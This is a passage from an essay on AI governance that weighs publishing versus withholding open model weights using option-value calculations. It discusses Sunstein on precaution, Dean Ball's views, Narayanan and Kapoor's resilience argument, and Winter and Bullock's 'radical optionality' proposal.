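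| Better defences halve the damage | 13 | 9 |
| Holding has a 10 per cent chance of doing permanent harm worth 50 | 7 | 4 |
| The damage would be ten times as large | −101 | 9 |

Most of the changes favour publishing, but only because the original damage was moderate. At that level of damage, a poor test is a reason to publish. If the damage would be ten times as large, publishing untested is much worse than never publishing, so the developer should wait for a test that catches at least 92.5 per cent of dangers and keep the model private for good if it can't get one.

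These sums count benefits and damage to everyone. A company that received the benefits and paid for none of the damage would value publishing at 19 and holding at 9. The 10 per cent chance of danger is also uncertain. With a perfect test, holding is better whenever the chance exceeds about 8 per cent, and experts' estimates of the danger from AI differ by far more than two percentage points.

Developers also have options between publishing and holding. If a company first offered the model through its own servers, it might earn 6 in the first period and discover 80 per cent of dangers from its customers' use. The economic case for this staged release is that it would be worth 6 + 9 − 2.4 = 12.6, more than either publishing now or keeping the model in the laboratory.

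Sunstein accepts this kind of reasoning despite his attack on the strong principle. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), he recommends that regulators who lack information about an irreversible harm pay for an "option" to prevent it later. But he points out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008) that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time moves only forwards. Option value concerns a narrower kind of irreversibility, the loss of flexibility, and publishing weights takes away much more flexibility than a year's delay usually does.

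### When precaution itself becomes permanent

A delay does reduce flexibility if the market or the law changes permanently in the meantime. In the example, publishing becomes the better choice if holding the model back has a 10 per cent chance of doing permanent harm worth more than 20, which is only a sixth of the damage that a dangerous model would do. Anyone who defends a precaution because some steps are final therefore also has to consider whether the precaution itself can be reversed.

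Dean Ball, the lead writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, is especially worried that early regulation will constrain later choices. Although he put the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80 to 90 per cent in a September 2025 interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, he argued that "regulation invites path dependency" and that governments do not yet know enough about AI's economics to take large steps. They might focus on rogue AI when the greater danger is concentrated power, or regulate models when they should regulate companies.

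His main example was open models. If AI companies become enormously powerful, widely available models might be one of the best checks on them, and an early rule could have destroyed that check. He conceded that open models might also turn out to be terrible, but argued that nobody knows yet.

*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) gives a historical example of a premature rule. In 1992 the United States passed a law to regulate home taping of music, and personal computers made most of it obsolete almost immediately. California nearly repeated the mistake in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047, an AI safety bill that covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. The governor vetoed it. A few months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of the base model. If SB 1047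 had become law, correcting the $100 million threshold would have required a new bill.

Ball opposed SB 1047. Models that reason through problems then impressed him, and the next year he supported the bill's successor, SB 53, which mainly makes developers publish their safety policies. He thinks governments should regulate this way, by reacting to what the technology turns out to do.

An important gap in his warning is that the absence of a rule can also become almost permanent, as the internet's lack of authentication did. If AI companies build their businesses around the freedom to publish anything, or around keeping everything closed, they will resist later rules that threaten those businesses, so waiting preserves the government's options only while the industry is still flexible.

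### The case for open by default

AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) applies the worry about permanent precaution to open weights. The essay criticises an emerging consensus among American companies to publish older models and keep the best ones behind paywalls. It warns that workers and public agencies would then have to rent essential tools from a handful of firms, which it calls "digital feudalism". Developers had by then shared more than 160,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen and 140,000 from Meta's Llama, which suggests how much experimentation would need a company's permission if the best models stayed closed.

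The essay proposes that governments permit powerful open models by default. Under this proposal, they would restrict a model only if it poses an unacceptable risk that no less burdensome measure can reduce, and the evidence reaches a minimum level of confidence. The essay concedes that developers may be unable to withdraw a model if they discover a dangerous ability after release.

That concession is hard to reconcile with the demand for confident evidence. In the option-value calculation, waiting is worthwhile because people don't yet know whether the model is safe and could learn more from a test. A rule that allows publication until the evidence is strong may therefore permit the irreversible step when a little more testing would be most valuable.

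The essay partly avoids this problem by accepting that governments could, if necessary, require outside evaluations and a documented decision before each frontier release. In practice, this would delay releases briefly, so the disagreement with a moderate supporter of precaution is mainly about what to do when the tests are inconclusive. The evidence has also changed since August 2025, when the essay said that the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages. Given what GLM-5.3 can do with Firefox's security fixes, a government could now meet a fairly demanding standard of evidence, at least for hacking.

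### Resilience instead of control

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and recommend putting most of the effort into resilience, which means preparing society to withstand and recover from harms that nobody can predict in detail. They favour measures that would be useful in many possible futures, such as better cyber defences, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few approved organisations, partly because a society that relies on a few systems is badly hurt when one of them fails.

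Their earlier blog post, *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, argued against such restrictions. Between 2012 and 2019, training an image-recognition system to a given standard became 44 times cheaper. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train would cost about $2.3 million seven years later, when far more people could afford to build it. They thought a licensing system could keep those people out only with extreme surveillance, and would gain a few years at most.

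Licensing could also create a monoculture, in which thousands of products use the same model. An attacker who found one flaw could exploit it in all of them. If all employers screened applicants with the same system, a person it wrongly rejected might be unable to get a job anywhere.

Resilience matters in the earlier calculation because good defences reduce the damage a dangerous model can do. If they cut that damage from 120 to below 100, publishing at once becomes better than holding, even with a perfect test. Defences also help against stolen models and foreign releases, which a domestic restriction cannot stop.

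Ball takes a similar approach to biological weapons. He wants to combine several imperfect barriers, such as safety practices by developers, screening by companies that make DNA to order, and monitoring for outbreaks. If three barriers each stopped 80 per cent of attempts independently, fewer than 1 per cent would get past all of them. But a skilled attacker who gets past one barrier is more likely to get past the next, so the actual share would be higher. Even a small failure rate could be unacceptable for an engineered pandemic.

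Control may be worthwhile even if it gains only a few years, depending on how long the takeoff lasts. A delay that would achieve little in a takeoff lasting decades might cover most of the dangerous period in one lasting five years, and hospitals and software companies could use it to strengthen their defences. The drawbacks of control are justified only if somebody uses the time to build resilience.

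### Building the capacity to act later

Winter and Bullock, both of the Institute for Law & AI, want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now but quickly acquire the people, information and legal powers they would need to regulate well. They call this strategy "radical optionality". It assumes that AI as significant as the Industrial Revolution may arrive within ten years, that nobody knows what it will be like, that it will eventually need some government oversight, and that building a competent regulator takes years.

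The proposed measures would impose little on companies. Developers would report to the government on their most capable models and publish the less sensitive parts of that information. Employees could warn officials about serious dangers without losing their jobs. Governments would pay for their own model evaluations, recruit experts, and help companies protect their weights from theft. Legislators would leave technical definitions to an agency, which could update them faster than legislators could amend a statute. According to Winter and Bullock, an abandoned American reporting rule would have required about five companies to send one email every few months.

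The word "radical" refers to the spending. If AI could transform civilisation, they argue, governments should spend almost any amount on measures that might help, even if a given measure has a 95 per cent chance of wasting the money. This part of the argument proves too much, because a small chance of enormous benefits can justify nearly anything. So can a small chance of preventing enormous harm, which is close to the reasoning that Sunstein attacks in the strong precautionary principle. A measure with a 5 per cent chance of helping might also have a 5 per cent chance of making things worse.

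Winter and Bullock acknowledge that under their strategy, regulators may look for reasons to use their new powers, and a government could use its control over AI against its opponents. They therefore leave broader emergency powers off their list and prefer abilities, such as testing models, that protect citizens without giving the government much power over them. Elected politicians would have to supervise the agencies, but that safeguard is weakest when the politicians themselves might misuse the agencies' powers.

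Preparing to regulate later does not keep every option open. If a developer publishes a dangerous model while the government is still recruiting staff for a new agency, the agency will be too late to stop the release. The government therefore needs at least one power it can use before a developer takes an irreversible step.

Winter and Bullock mention one possible tool, an "if-then" rule, which has no effect until a specified condition occurs. Developers would have to evaluate a model before publishing it, but could remain free to publish unless the evaluation found, for example, that the model could carry out a serious cyberattack without expert help. This would also follow Sunstein's suggestion to match the response to the evidence, so that weak signs of danger lead to more research, stronger signs to public disclosure and still stronger ones to legal controls.

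The losses from such a rule would depend largely on how good and how fast the tests were. In the original example, holding the model for a whole period was worthwhile only if the test caught more than 83 per cent of dangers. If a well-staffed agency could finish in a tenth of that time, the loss from delay would fall from 10 to 1. With a perfect test, the value of holding the model would then rise from 9 to about 17. Even with a test that caught only one danger in ten, holding the model would be slightly better than publishing it untested.
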